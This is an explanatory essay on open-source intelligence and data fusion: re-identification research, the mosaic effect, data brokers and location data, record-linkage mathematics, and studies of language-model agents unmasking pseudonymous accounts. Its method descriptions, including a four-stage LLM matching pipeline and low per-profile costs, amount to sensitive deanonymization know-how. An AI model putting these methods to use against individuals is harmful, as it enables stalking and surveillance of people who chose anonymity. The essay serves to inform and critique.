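# AI and the Combining of Open-Source Intelligence: Privacy, Power and Nonproliferation

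## Open-source intelligence and why combining sources reveals more

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence produced from information that the public can lawfully see, request or buy. Analysts seldom find their answer in a single source, so they combine several, which can reveal things that none of them contains alone.

An early and much-cited case involves the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. In the 1990s, patient data from US hospitals circulated among researchers and companies without names or addresses, but often with the patient's ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and gender. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) describes paying twenty dollars for the voter registration list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which contained no health information but gave each voter's name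 and address along with the same three details. The Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* recounts that matching the two sources on those details was enough to pick out Weld's medical information.

### What counts as open source

Publicly available information is open to anyone, such as news, company registries, social media posts and free satellite imagery. Commercially available information is data for sale, such as the location records that phone apps generate. Much of it comes from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists cars and household appliances among the sources, and foreign adversaries among the buyers, in its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). The official definition, in the Intelligence Community's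 *Commercially Available Information*, also includes data that a company supplies exclusively to a government, as long as it isn't compelled to by a court order or similar means. Some of what an agency classifies as commercially available was therefore never offered to the public, and is not open-source in the sense used here.

Open-source intelligence is older than the internet. In the Second World War, the BBC and the US government both ran services that monitored foreign broadcasts and translated them for officials. Commercial satellites and social media later gave people outside government access to much richer material. The investigative group Bellingcat, which Eliot Higgins founded in 2014, became known for tracing the missile launcher that shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine, using photographs and videos that bystanders had posted. Within the US government, ODNI's *ICD 301*,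 a 2006 directive, told intelligence agencies to coordinate before acquiring major new open-source tools and to share what they gathered. In December 2024, ODNI set rules for how analysts cite public and commercial data, including services that run on AI, as Federal News Network reported.

Data fusion means joining different sources' records of the same person, company, place or event. The Carnegie Council's *Data Fusion & Surveillance* gives the example of police who combine emergency dispatch records with data from licence plate readers to list every vehicle near a crime. Re-identification is a kind of data fusion that links an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a named person, as Sweeney did with the hospital data.

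Two measures describe how well such matching works. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. In a later test, Sweeney's team looked at volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, about 579 of whom had given their ZIP code, birth date and gender. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney put names to 241 of these profiles, and that the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames and variants as correct. Precision was 97%, but recall was only about 40%. Low recall matters little to a searcher who wants just one match in a large file, but low precision harms the people who are wrongly identified. Even at 97% precision, about seven of the 241 profiles carried the wrong person's name.

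### The mosaic effect

Harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined. This is called the mosaic effect, and US government lawyers did much to develop the idea as a reason for withholding records. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and a requester can collect many small releases over the years. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), a federal appeals court compared each item of intelligence to a jigsaw piece, which may help to place other pieces even when it has no obvious importance itself.

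William Webster, then director of the FBI, quoted that passage in a 1982 article about Operation Mosaic, a test the bureau had run. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of the article in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), Webster worried that a reader could combine innocuous releases with records released at another time, or with private knowledge, and so learn about the FBI's sources and investigations. According to a records request on MuckRock's *Operation Mosaic* page, the test showed that released documents could give away an informant. Outsiders have had little chance to check this. Ryan Shapiro, a researcher, was still suing for the files in 2019, when the judges found that the FBI had not properly explained why it was handing over so few.

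The legal scholar David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how agencies pressed the argument harder after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen judges the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify. An agency can claim that almost any document might complete somebody's picture, and the requester, who does not know what the other pieces are, cannot show otherwise. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world but notes that people usually offer it as an argument for something. Judges have since applied the same reasoning to constitutional law on police surveillance.

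### Practical obscurity

In 1989 the US Supreme Court applied a related idea to protect a private person. A CBS correspondent had asked the FBI for the rap sheet, or criminal record, of a man named Charles Medico. The correspondent could have gathered the arrest information from local courthouses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The Court still let the FBI withhold the file, citing the privacy interest in the rap sheet's "practical obscurity". According to Justice Department guidance on the ruling, the Court saw rap sheets as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information", regardless of whether each entry was public.

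The term now covers any protection that exists only because finding and joining information takes too much effort. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, complains that the ruling has had far-reaching effects on access to public records, and journalists have reason to dislike a rule that closes a file because it makes information easy to get. The ruling also gave Medico fairly little protection, since it governed only what the FBI had to release under FOIA. Anyone willing to put in the effort of driving to the courthouses could still have built the same file.

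### How few facts single a person out

Researchers then began to measure how much data must be combined to undo anonymity. Sweeney explained the voter list by counting the possible combinations of ZIP code, gender and birth date. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, two recorded genders and 36,500 possible birth dates across a hundred years, which makes 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If each voter were equally likely to have any combination, about 86% would share theirs with nobody. The real figure is lower because voters cluster in some ages and districts. Sweeney calls such a set of fields a quasi-identifier, because together the fields can identify someone as a name can.

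Using summaries of the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender. The share fell to 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Golle repeated the analysis on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and estimated 63% with ZIP codes. Naming the people who are unique also requires a second list that includes names. Such lists have gaps, which is one reason Sweeney could name only 42% of the genome volunteers who had given all three details.

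The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argued that such results are not an indictment of de-identification, the practice of removing names and blurring other details. The objection has some force for data of this kind. If only the year of birth is published instead of the full date, Cambridge has just 1,000 combinations, with about 55 voters for each.

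But blurring works only if the publisher knows which fields can identify people. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that in some datasets nearly any field can. They used a file of about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, which Netflix, then a DVD rental company, had published without names for a contest to improve its recommendations. Their algorithm starts from a few ratings that a searcher already knows and scores every record in the file against them. Rarely rated films count for more, because each film has a weight of 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore weighs two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The algorithm declares a match only if the best record's score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores, and otherwise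 returns no answer.

Eight film ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even when two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68% of the records. Narayanan and Shmatikov note that someone might learn that much by chatting with a colleague about films.

The best-known part of the study, the match with the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), was far smaller than its reputation suggests. IMDb is a public site where people post ratings, often under their own names. Its terms restricted automated collection, so Narayanan and Shmatikov tried only a few dozen users and found two of them in the Netflix file. Both matches were extremely strong, at 28 and 15 standard deviations clear of the next candidate, while nearly all the other users scored no more than two. From one subscriber's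 private history, they inferred his or her politics and guessed at his or her religion, neither of which the public ratings revealed. Narayanan and Shmatikov stress that this was a proof of concept and does not show what share of IMDb users a searcher could find.

People's movements are just as distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with locations given hourly and only as precisely as the network's antennas allowed. Four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that formula, data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

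Critics replied that 1.5 million people is a small population. One, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out about 1% of people in a dataset of around 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on real records. The method assumes that every person who is not unique has exactly one double, which yields the lowest possible estimate. Starting from 200,000 people and two known points, it predicts that 30% of people will be unique in a dataset of one million, but the measured figure was about 70%. Their own model predicts 93% for 60 million people and four points, though they extrapolated this from the records of one million people. The lower bound they derive mathematically is 22%, or 87% with a fifth point. The critics were right that size offers some protection,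 but they seem to have greatly overstated how much.

A unique trail of locations does not identify anyone until someone matches it with outside facts about where a known person was. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes a case in New York, where paparazzi pictures on social media often showed a taxi's identification number. Someone who looked through the pictures for these numbers could follow celebrities through a published file of taxi journeys.

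### The work that still needed a person

The classic studies all began with tidy data, in which a birth date or a film rating sits in a labelled column that a computer can compare directly with another. Most open-source material is unstructured or inconsistent. A forum user might mention a former employer in one post and a long commute in another, months apart. A shipping record might spell a Chinese company's name differently from the company's own website. Before matching can start, someone has to read the text, often in a foreign language, or study the image, and pick out what matters. Then someone has to judge whether two records that nearly agree concern the same person or firm.

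Skilled people could always combine sources this way, but it was slow. The Carnegie Council observes that police never had the resources to track everyone they suspected. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason why pseudonymous accounts stayed largely safe despite decades of re-identification research. Attackers needed either structured data or many hours of an expert's time, and they reserved the expert for high-value targets.

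Large language models (LLMs) now do this reading and judging. These AI models are trained on text and can read, write and reason over documents and often images. When connected to tools such as web search, they can work as AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. In one set of experiments, Lermen and colleagues paid between one and four dollars per profile for an agent to look for the person behind it. They note that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, so the main change is the cost. Their conclusion that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for pseudonymous users goes somewhat further than the evidence, because they acknowledge that the profiles in that test were much easier to identify than most.

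Even so, combining sources has become much cheaper for everyone at once. An inspector trying to trace a front company that buys parts for a weapons programme can check far more suppliers than before. A man trying to find a former partner who has moved away to escape him can now afford a search that he would once have had to pay a detective to do. The people in the records can be harmed even when the information is accurate. The Carnegie Council imagines a police officer who takes camera footage of eight people at a religious centre, adds phone locations and social media records, and produces a watchlist of a hundred people who may be associated with the religious movement. In this scenario, anyone on the list loses access to flights, welfare benefits and certain jobs, even if the match is correct.

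## How scattered records are joined into one profile

Anyone combining open sources must first obtain them. Some are free, but others cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The gaps in one source often determine which source an analyst turns to next.

### What the sources show and what they cost

Satellite images show buildings, vehicles and ships, and how a site changes over time. In an image where each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, a parked car is about nine pixels long and a person is about one pixel across, so such images are useful for watching places but cannot identify anyone. Geopera's *How Much Does Satellite Imagery Cost in 2026?* notes that the European Sentinel-2 and American Landsat satellites supply free images at 10 and 30 metres per pixel. Companies such as Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus sell much sharper ones. The US reseller LandInfo (2026) charges $15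 per square kilometre for a 50-centimetre colour image from Vantor's archive and $25 for a new one. Both have a minimum order of 25 square kilometres, so the smallest purchases cost $375 and $625. SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025) lists archive images of similar sharpness at $8 per square kilometre, with a minimum order of five square kilometres, or $40.

Vantor's archive goes back to 1999, according to NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026), but it shows a place only on the days a satellite photographed it. Clouds may also hide the building an analyst needs to see, and LandInfo's standard terms allow up to 15% cloud cover in a new Vantor image. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. SkyFi sells archived radar scenes from the company ICEYE for $450 each, though they take more skill to interpret than photographs do.

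Ships broadcast their identity and position over a radio system, AIS, and aircraft do the same over ADS-B. SkyFi charges $257,250 a year for AIS data on all vessels, $25,725 a year for up to 500, and about $85 for a single day's data on 500. Hobbyists with cheap receivers collect ADS-B signals and pool them on public websites, so following one aircraft is often free. Both systems have gaps where there are no receivers, and crews can hide by switching off their transmitters or sending false positions.

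Bills of lading list a shipment's sender, receiver and goods. Commercial aggregators buy or collect these records in many countries and sell them in bulk. Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021), in *Signals in the Noise*, report that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, holds more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers. They warn that keeping such data up to date is expensive. Coverage varies by country, and the descriptions of goods are often too vague to be conclusive. For example, a record may list a lathe without enough detail to tell whether it is a type that needs an export licence.

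Company registries provide some details that shipping records lack, such as directors and registered addresses. Britain's is free to search, while others charge for each document, and some, like Delaware's, do not list a company's owners.

Financial records are the hardest to obtain openly, since banks keep most of them private. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception because anyone can read Bitcoin's ledger of transactions for free. The ledger identifies the parties by strings of characters, and specialist firms sell software intended to link those strings to names. Oerlemans and Langenhuijzen (2024), in *Balancing National Security and Privacy*, list cryptocurrency transactions and leaked data sets among the extras that sellers of OSINT tools offer.

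Social media posts reveal friendships, opinions, travel and faces. Reading them is free, but reading thousands takes staff or software. Penlink, a US surveillance company, sells a search tool called Tangles that covers platforms from Facebook and TikTok to Telegram groups, according to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. In 2024 the Texas Department of Public Safety signed a five-year Tangles contract worth $5.3 million for 230 users, or about $4,600 per user per year. Such tools miss private accounts and deleted posts, and they depend on platforms that may object. Meta banned Cobwebs Technologies, the developer of Tangles, in 2021.

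Tangles also covers Facebook Marketplace and the payment app Venmo. A marketplace listing links goods to a seller and usually includes a rough location and photographs that may show more than the seller intended. Listings are free to view, but they often disappear once the item sells, and the seller may be using an alias.

### Location data from phone apps

App location data reveal more about private life than any of these. Citizen Lab describes two main ways the data reach brokers. First, many app makers include other companies' code in their apps, and that code collects data from the phone and sends them to those companies. Second, whenever an app displays an advert, companies bid for the space in an auction that takes under a second and sends details about the user to dozens or hundreds of bidders. This happens to the average European a few hundred times a day.

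Each location record pairs a time and a place with an advertising ID, a code that identifies the phone. The US Federal Trade Commission disputes advertisers' long-standing claim that these codes are anonymous. It says they "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers.

Penlink sells access to such data through Webloc, an add-on to Tangles. Sales documents describe records from up to 500 million devices, going back up to three years. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, spent about $90,000 on the two products over 2022 and 2023, and US immigration authorities bought one-year licences worth up to $2.3 million. Documents from 2021 also list users' age, gender and interests, but Penlink told Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only locations tied to device identifiers.

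Raw data can even be free, because brokers give samples to potential subscribers. Reporters from five European newsrooms used samples containing 278 million locations in Belgium to find the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, according to *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*. An earlier sample covered 137 countries and contained locations from around 40,000 apps. heise online's *Location tracking is widespread* reports that a breach at the broker Gravy Analytics exposed data from at least 15,000 apps.

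Apple's restrictions on tracking have reduced the supply of precise locations. When a broker has no GPS reading, it may guess the city from the phone's internet address, and the industry admits that much of its location data is wrong. Citizen Lab argues that these inaccuracies hardly matter to someone watching one known phone, as long as that phone is in the data. They matter much more when police start from a crime scene and look for any phone that was nearby, because a wrong coordinate can implicate someone who was never there.

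### Collecting records and extracting details

Joining these sources takes five steps: collecting the records, extracting names and other details, deciding which records concern the same person or thing, linking the results in a graph, and querying the graph.

Collecting data used to require a separate program for each website, but commercial tools then automated much of this work. Oerlemans and Langenhuijzen describe tools that query hundreds of sources with one search and offer paid modules, some of which merge several data sets into one with billions of data points. The customer doesn't need to hold the data. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by a European think tank, distinguishes buying a data set from searching one through a seller's platform. It adds that an intelligence agency could also set up a shell company to collect data directly from advertising auctions.

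Language models make collection more flexible. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes agents that alternate between reasoning and acting. Such an agent runs a search, reads the result and uses it to choose the next tool. If it finds an address on an invoice, it can look for other companies at that address, even though nobody programmed that step.

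Extraction turns text into fields that a computer can compare. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, give the example of a sentence stating that John Smith lives at 23 Main St W. in Durham. Software has to separate the name, house number, road and city, and expand the road to "Main Street West" so that it matches other records. Older programs could search free text only for the kinds of detail their developers had trained them to find, such as names and places. A language model needs only an instruction in ordinary words. If asked to list every hint about where a forum user works, it can pick out a remark about night shifts on a hospital ward, in any of dozens of languages.

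It can also make up details. More than twenty of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed raise this concern, but only one measured how often it happened in a complete OSINT system. The error is hard to catch later because an invented employer looks the same in a table as a real one.

### Deciding whether two records match

Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same person or thing. This would be easy if every record carried a reliable identifying number. In 1946 Halbert Dunn, who coined the term "record linkage", proposed using birth certificate numbers to join each person's records into a "Book of Life", as Binette and Steorts recount. Governments have partly achieved this with passport and social security numbers, but forum posts and shipping records rarely include them.

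In 1959, Howard Newcombe and colleagues published the first computerised method for matching records by personal details that might be wrong. They wanted to match 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records, using names, initials, ages and birthplaces. Comparing every birth with every marriage would have taken about 3.9 billion comparisons, so they compared only records whose surnames had the same phonetic code, a shortcut that statisticians call blocking. They found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were wrong. A mistake in the blocking field, here a badly misspelt surname, keeps a true pair from being compared.

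Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the approach into a general theory in 1969. For each field, their method uses the probability *m* that the field agrees if the two records really match, and the probability *u* that it agrees if they do not. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. Each field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by *m/u*, and each field that disagrees multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is normally less than one.

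Suppose an investigator has an entry from an old membership list and wants to find the same person in a large directory. The numbers below are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m/u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 0.015 | 65 |
| Town | 0.90 | 0.002 | 450 |
| Employer | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 9,000 |

If a directory entry agrees on surname, birth year and town, the combined ratio is about 28 million. The probability that the entry is the right person also depends on the size of the directory. If it lists *N* people and exactly one of them is the right person, the odds for any given entry start at 1 to *N* − 1. With a million people, the three agreements raise the odds to about 28 to 1, a probability of about 96%. With 330 million, roughly the population of the United States, they raise the odds to about 0.085 to 1, or 8%.

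The chance that an unrelated person matches on all three fields is 0.001 × 0.015 × 0.002, or three in 100 million. A directory of a million people will probably contain no such stranger, but one of 330 million will contain about ten. Very few of those ten will also work for the same company, so if the employer matches too, the probability that the records belong to the same person rises above 99% in the larger directory.

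Software has to estimate *m* and *u*, either from pairs that people have checked or from how often values agree across the data set. It can also use a separate *u* for each value, because two records that share the first name Xander are more likely to match than two that share John. Rarely rated films likewise counted for more in the Netflix study.

Fellegi and Sunter used two cut-off scores to sort pairs of records into links, non-links, and possible links that a person should check. They proved that, for any chosen error rates, their rule leaves the fewest pairs to check. But people must choose the cut-offs, which *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls a subjective process. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An 8% match may be a useful lead for a journalist with time to check it, but it is too weak to justify refusing someone a visa.

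These methods are now free and easy to use. Splink, a software package that the Ministry of Justice developed, is not limited to one kind of record, so it can match companies as well as people, according to Data in government's *Splink* (2022). The ministry uses it to link people's records across prisons, probation and the courts, according to its *Splink Master Record*.

### What language models change about matching

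The Fellegi–Sunter method needs fields that both records share, and two texts about the same man may not have any. One might be a forum post complaining about the morning ferry, and the other a staff page that gives his office on an island. A language model can compare the texts directly and judge whether they plausibly describe one person. This is probably the biggest change at any of the five steps, because older systems could not match such material at all.

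However, a model's match rating is not a measured *m/u*, because a model that compares two texts has no information about how many other people take that ferry unless someone supplies it. It may therefore rate a match as near certain when ten strangers would fit equally well. A more careful design would have the model extract the clues and then estimate from population data how rare each one is. Some guesswork would remain, because nobody publishes statistics on clues such as complaints about a ferry.

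### Linking the results in a graph

After matching, the software merges all the records about one person or company into a single node in a graph. Lines between nodes represent relationships, such as "is a director of", "sent goods to" or "lives at". The graph makes indirect connections easy to find. For example, two companies with different names, owners and products might both be registered at the same person's home.

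Merging records also means settling conflicts between them, such as different birth years. Binette and Steorts treat this as a separate step, in which software builds one representative record from several. An analyst who sees only the merged record may not learn that the sources disagreed.

The US company Palantir's Gotham platform works in this way, mostly with data that its customers already hold. According to Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025), it breaks an agency's data into small components and connects them in a single searchable web. Palantir calls the components objects, such as people, vehicles and events. Objects have properties, such as a date of birth, and links to other objects. Palantir calls the overall scheme an ontology. For example, an arrest report could become a person, an address, a car and an event, and the car could then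 link to sightings from licence plate readers.

Police, immigration agencies and others can search the combined records in Palantir's Gotham software for details as specific as a tattoo. Work that once took weeks of checking separate systems can take hours or less. Much of the material is not open-source, since it may include police files and private messages that investigators obtained by subpoena. Techdirt points out that the software is proprietary, so the public and elected officials can't see how it weighs evidence or why it highlights a particular connection.

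Webloc can also link devices that were in the same places. Citizen Lab recounts a case described by a Texas sheriff, whose officers were investigating a driver and had found a shop receipt. An analyst searched for phones that had been at both that shop and an immigration checkpoint, and found six. The sheriff did not say whether this led to an arrest. According to a Webloc sales document, mapping where a phone spends its days and nights reveals its owner's workplace and home, which are often enough to find a name. Being in the same place is weak evidence of a relationship, however, since strangers may take the same train every morning.

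### Asking the graph questions

Using graph software traditionally required knowing a query language, or at least training in a complicated set of menus. Language models let an analyst ask a question in plain words and get a written summary back. Penlink sells one such assistant, CoAnalyst. When Hungary's security services renewed their licences in March 2026, they bought almost two dozen for CoAnalyst and six for Webloc, according to Citizen Lab and its reporting partner VSquare.

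A written answer can easily hide how strong the evidence is. If the software stored a match with 8% probability and one with 99% probability as the same kind of link, the answer will present both as equally certain. Binette and Steorts recommend carrying the uncertainty through every stage, including blocking, and warn that ignoring it leads to overconfident conclusions. A model could report the probability of each link, but only if the system's builders stored it in the graph.

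### Where joining breaks

The worked example assumes that fields agree or disagree independently and that exactly one person in the directory is the right one. Both assumptions often fail. If there is only a 1% chance that the person is in the million-name directory, the probability that an entry agreeing on all three fields is the right person falls from 96% to about 22%. The rule also scores each pair separately, so it may link several entries to the same record. At most one of those links can be correct unless the directory contains duplicates.

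Fields are often correlated. Suppose the employer in the example is a factory that employs one in twenty of the town's residents. Among strangers who share the town, the chance of sharing the employer is 0.05 instead of 0.0001. Agreement on employer then multiplies the odds of a match by 18 instead of 9,000. The probability of a match among 330 million people is about 60%, but software that treats the fields as independent would still report more than 99%. Binette and Steorts cite research suggesting that correlation matters less in practice when the fields distinguish people well. In that research, a model that allowed for correlation beat the simple rule when the fields were poor, but the two did about equally well when the fields were good.

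Shared names cause similar problems. One analysis of MEDLINE, a database of medical research, found that more than two thirds of authors shared a name with someone else, and that 15,980 papers were by authors named "J. Lee". If one person in a hundred had the surname in the worked example, instead of one in a thousand, the probability of a match would drop from 96% to 74%.

Relatives are especially hard to tell apart because they may share a surname, an address and even a first name. Binette and Steorts give the example of two reports of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, which have similar names and the same date and place of death. The reports could describe one victim, or a father and son. One wrong link can merge two people's entire histories, because a program that links record A to B and B to C will normally treat A and C as records of the same person too.

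Old records tend to cause missed matches. People move, marry and change jobs, and a broker's file may be years behind. If the person in the worked example has moved, so that only the surname and birth year agree, the probability that the records belong to the same person, among a million candidates, falls from 96% to less than 1%. A system that requires perfect agreement is even more likely to miss matches. Under Georgia's "exact match" law, a typing error or an outdated record could put a voter's registration on hold, and Binette and Steorts cite research showing that this could mostly affect voters who are not white.

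The method assumes these errors are accidental, but someone who forges records can choose which fields agree. A buyer for a weapons programme may set up a company with a new name and address to avoid matching a sanctions list, or copy a respectable firm's details so that the buyer's records are matched to that firm. A simple name search can also miss honest records. Arterburn and colleagues give the invented example of "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd.", which might appear in trade data as "Big Tech Electric".

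The best defence is to compare details that are harder to change than a name. A model that used addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names flagged up to twice as many shipments by known companies as a conventional search. Arterburn and colleagues also suggest checking trade data against satellite images and ship positions, which may be harder to manipulate. These checks help less with a newly formed front company, which has few past shipments to compare and may not yet have a building to photograph.

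## Identifying people from their writing and photographs

A pseudonymous account has no real name to match, so a searcher has to start from the remarks in its posts. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from such remarks. According to *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026), the study used real Reddit profiles and also found that a chatbot could draw out further clues in conversation.

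Casoria and Romano built a newer profiling system and tested it on consenting participants' public social media data. For facts that participants had stated, it scored 97.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Its inferences about things they had not stated scored 4.73 out of 5. Models are less dependable when they have little data. Casoria and Romano cite research in which models still guessed people's demographics from sparse X accounts, with systematic biases.

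### Naming the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify a person from a list of traits. So that they could verify the identities, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their account pages. A model summarised each user's posts, removing names, web addresses and handles that would lead straight to the user but leaving in employers, towns, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then searched the web for the person described.

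It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. This means 90% of the names it gave were correct, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, and named the wrong person for five. It also identified nine of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software forum, and named the wrong person for one. After the researchers removed the direct identifiers, many of the career posts discussed only general software topics and could have come from thousands of people.

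### Matching accounts in bulk

The agent relied on a commercial search engine, so Lermen and colleagues could not tell how much of its success came from the model. They therefore built a second system that compares two fixed collections of profiles without searching the web. It works in four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the extract stage, a model reads a user's posts and summarises the identifying details. In the search stage, software turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing embeddings takes little computation, so the software can check tens of thousands of candidates and keep the closest hundred or so. Older record linkage used blocking for the same purpose. In the reason stage, a model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely candidate, or none, and in some versions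 a stronger model then checks the chosen pair. In the calibrate stage, each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the researchers discard matches below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off improves precision but lowers recall.

In the main test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A stalker who knows someone's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account would face a similar task. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix algorithm to use details such as employers, cities and programming languages.

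| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The embeddings are good at shortlisting accounts but often fail to rank the right one first. Having a model read the shortlist raises recall at 99% precision about tenfold. Extra reasoning effort matters only at the strictest setting, which allows very few mistakes.

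The Netflix algorithm was designed for film ratings, so this may not have been a fair comparison. Lermen and colleagues also ran a test closer to its original purpose. They took 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in the main film forum and in smaller ones, and tried to match each user's activity in the two places using only opinions about films. The older method again found almost nobody at high precision. The new system found 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. Its success depended heavily on how much people had shared. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

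### Larger pools and rarer matches

A real searcher may face far more than 89,000 candidates. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2% in the full pool. Recall fell by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in candidates. Extrapolating that trend gives a recall of about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million.

At 99% precision, the same scaling test gives a recall of 33.0% for the full pool, compared with 45.1% in the table, though both figures seem to be for the same task. A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision then allows only four or five wrong ones, so a couple of extra mistakes could change the measured recall substantially.

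These tests also guarantee that the right account is somewhere in the pool. Outside the laboratory, the person may have no second account at all. Lermen and colleagues allow for this with a formula:

Precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the base rate, the share of the people searched for who have a match. *R* is recall, *W* is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong one, and *F* is the share of people without a match for whom it picks someone anyway. When π is small, few people have a match, so even a tiny *F* can produce more wrong matches than right ones.

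They estimated these rates from Reddit users whose comment histories they split into an earlier and a later half. They report that the system would find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The data can't really support that claim, because 90% precision at that base rate requires *F* to be no more than about one in a million, and the test included only about 5,000 people without a match. If *F* were actually one in 10,000, a test of that size would more likely than not produce no errors, yet only about 8% of the system's matches would be correct at that base rate.

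### Do the results apply to ordinary accounts?

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures are probably too high, because people who link their real names to an account may not have been trying to hide. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for other accounts, because they see no reason for a well-calibrated system to guess wrongly more often about an average profile.

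Even if that is true, precision can fall. The web-searching agent named the wrong person for about 7% of the Hacker News users. If it did the same for ordinary accounts but correctly identified only 10% of them, fewer than six in ten of its answers would be right, compared with nine in ten in the test. The error rate also varied across the tests, from 3% for the career forum to 20% for the academics, although those groups were very small.

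A later study, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), allows a better check. It used a model to write 822 artificial interviews, each based on the public record of a real person who had appeared on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. It then removed the names and asked models to identify the people. The five best of the 15 set-ups each correctly identified 47% to 48% of them.

Models gave a confidence rating for each name they proposed. For the six strongest set-ups, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of those rated highly. Some other models' ratings were much less reliable. For example, only 44% of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "high" were correct.

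Results also differed greatly by occupation. On average, the set-ups confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Precision for confident answers was 90% for professors and 48% for actors, which implies about six wrong names per hundred interviews in each group. The argument that the error rate carries over therefore holds up fairly well here, but a confident answer about an actor was about as likely to be wrong as right. Actors share their credits with large casts, whereas a professor's publications and post often fit only one person. These results come from people with a public presence, and Wen and Li warn against reading them as estimates for the whole population.

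Other researchers have repeated older attacks with general-purpose models. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents a pool of 1,000 records and two slightly altered ratings from a Netflix subscriber. GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original algorithm. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, and its results varied widely between runs. They also used search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches related to the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent identified 10 of the people behind them.

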